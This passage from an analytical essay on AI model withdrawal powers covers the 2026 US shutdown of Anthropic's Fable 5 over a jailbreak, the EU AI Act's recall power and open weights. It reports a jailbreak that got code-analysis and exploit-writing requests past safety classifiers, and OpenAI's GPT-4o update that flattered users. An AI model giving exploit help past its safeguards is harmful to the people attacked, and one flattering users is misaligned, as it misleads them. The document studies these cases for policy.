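A power to withdraw a product also affects what the firm does before launch. The firm loses its income if the authority pulls the product, so if tests are cheap, it may test for longer to make withdrawal less likely. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reaches a less reassuring result for a setting in which the regulator can investigate only after launch and the firm must choose between spending on the product and on research into its harms.

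If the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator leaves the product on sale while the harm is unknown and fines the firm once someone proves it. Research into harm can then only cost the firm money. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product when the harm is unknown and imposes the maximum fine when it is known, so the firm earns nothing either way. In both cases, the firm does no research. To get firms to look for harm, the law has to make the regulator act less efficiently later, for example by limiting fines on a very dangerous product so that a firm can still profit from it after disclosing the harm.

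Figueroa and colleagues mainly consider products that firms can't easily modify once the harm is known. That description fits published weights better than a hosted model, which the developer can repair. Still, their result is a good reason not to rely on withdrawal alone.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States tried emergency withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer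 than 5% of sessions.

In outside testing that Anthropic had arranged, bug bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and didn't find one. Outside red-teaming organisations didn't either, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The US government also took part in the testing. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times about the planned launch and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

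| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's export-control order arrives |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |
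| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

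The order required a licence before any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through Fable 5's guardrails, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the administration then issued the order reluctantly. Sacks described the jailbreak as giving access to something close to a working cyber weapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic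 had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. The company also said that the directive gave no details of the security concern, and that recalling models over jailbreaks like this one would halt new releases across the industry.

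Anthropic acknowledged in its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, but her reasoning is persuasive because people who defend software need to ask a model this kind of question.

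The published evidence favors Anthropic on the technical dispute. The government has not released a case for its view, and it restored access after a repair aimed at one technique, which would be odd if it thought any jailbreak of Fable 5 was intolerable. The government's claim that Anthropic could have done more has some merit, because the company did build a repair within three weeks. But no one could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or remove the model in that time was in practice a demand to remove it.

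The jailbreak may not have been the whole reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with it. The government had also approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Anthropic and the government were already in court over the supply-chain designation.

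### The repair and its false alarms

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure Fable 5's resistance to other jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, but the number could be large. Suppose 100 of a million coding requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it stops will be harmless. Users whose requests are stopped still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which makes a wrong flag less harmful.

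Anthropic had set its safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety. It argues that Amazon's technique got only requests of this kind through. If so, the safeguards worked roughly as designed, and the government treated a bypass of the safety margin as a bypass of the protection against dangerous requests. An official who had seen only the jailbreak could hardly have told the two apart.

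There was no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that scores each jailbreak on four questions: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first question. But because developers and their investors are writing the scale, it needs an outside check before a government relies on it.

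### Speed without a standard

The shutdown was complete less than five hours after the order arrived, and the model had been public for about three and a half days. If attackers had been using a dangerous jailbreak, few other remedies would have stopped them as quickly. A hosted model can therefore have a very short *T* once somebody decides to act.

Finding the flaw was the less certain part. Thousands of hours of testing before release had missed this technique, and a friendly company found it within two days of launch. An attacker who found it first would have kept quiet. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days on models of this class so it can look for such misuse. Still, one quick discovery doesn't show how long the next would take.

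The legal power behind the order was poorly suited to the purpose. The government hasn't published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably used a letter that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company, without the usual public rulemaking. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

A model's weights fit export law fairly well because they are technology that someone could send abroad. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American computers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein considers the order legally plausible but calls the letter "standardless". Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that its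 legal basis was very shaky.

With a published standard, Anthropic would have known what it had to prove to get its model back, and it would have been easier to judge whether the government was treating the company like its rivals. An unnamed official told Axios after the fact that other models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. That is the beginning of a rule, but Executive Order 14409 contains nothing like it. In its statement, Anthropic repeated Amodei's view that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law.

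The shutdown was fast but disruptive. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, well over half the length of the four-week review in the example. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to look for every internal tool that called the models, including tools that switched to the newest version automatically, and to check whether a replacement would meet their own rules. Older Claude models stayed online, so most customers lost only the newer models' improvements.

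Building on a product is risky when a regulator may reopen its decision at any time. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when a regulator does better to promise not to revisit a decision. Such a promise would be reckless for a frontier model, but a promise to reopen the decision only on stated grounds would give customers some of the same assurance.

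A member of Parliament quoted by Nolan said British hospitals had been using Fable 5, and politicians in France and Britain saw the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might now tell the government less about their models. If they did, the people who could act on the next flaw would learn of it later.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

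Developers also withdraw models without being ordered to. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI wrote in May that it had finished releasing the update on April 25 and saw by April 27 that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

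The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It had no launch test for flattery. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, since people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

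This withdrawal was easier than Anthropic's because OpenAI agreed that there was a problem and had an older version ready. In Henry and colleagues' model, a firm earns as much from a bad product as from a good one, so it withdraws the bad one only if liability or a regulator gives it a reason to. OpenAI also had a reputation to protect, since millions of people could see the fault and make fun of it. But a developer has less reason to hurry if only a few criminals have noticed a fault, or if users enjoy it.

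### The European power to order withdrawal

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had explicit power under Article 93 of the AI Act to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means getting the system back from those who have it or disabling it. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

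The procedure is more orderly than an export letter. The Commission can evaluate the model itself, and the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission requests anything. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These steps take time, and the Act sets no deadline for completing them.

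The standard is also vague. The Commission may require measures to reduce a risk when its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For withdrawal, the article requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". A developer in Anthropic's position would get a clearer process from the Commission than Anthropic got from the US government, but it would not know much better how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify withdrawal.

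Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also promised to take corrective steps, which can include withdrawing a model, if they judge that its risks are unacceptable or may soon become so. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) adds that models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act's rules.

A European order covers only the European market. For a hosted model, this is enough to protect users in Europe from the model's own faults, but not from an attacker elsewhere who uses the model against them.

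### Open weights

None of these powers can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. If someone found a dangerous use for the model, Moonshot could stop offering it and hosting sites could delete their copies, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

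A repair has the same limitation. Anthropic could put a new classifier between Fable 5 and every user within weeks. Someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can omit such a classifier, so safeguards built into the weights are more durable. For example, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, although a determined user may be able to retrain a copy on that material.

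The waiting rule implies that the longest worthwhile review is *s × p × D × T / B*. In the example, this is a third of a week for each week that harm would last. If a developer can find and end the harm within a week, as OpenAI did with its update, the benefits lost by waiting more than two or three days outweigh the harm prevented. If harm from an open-weight model would continue for a year, until better defences or newer models made it irrelevant, a review of up to 17 weeks would be worthwhile.

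Supporters of open weights can fairly object to using the same *D* in both calculations. If criminals can already get similar help elsewhere, publishing another model adds little harm, and *D* should count only the added harm. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model closely. And because the weights can't be recalled, users don't lose access to them. The European customers who lost Fable 5 overnight would have kept a model running on their own computers. These are good arguments when a model is far behind the frontier, but they weaken as the gap closes.

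Moonshot released its model 12 days before publishing the weights, and until then it could still have withheld them. As a compromise, a law could treat publishing the weights as a separate deployment with its own notice, so that evidence from hosted use could still affect the decision to publish. Twelve days would have been long enough to notice a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but probably not to detect a careful criminal using the model.
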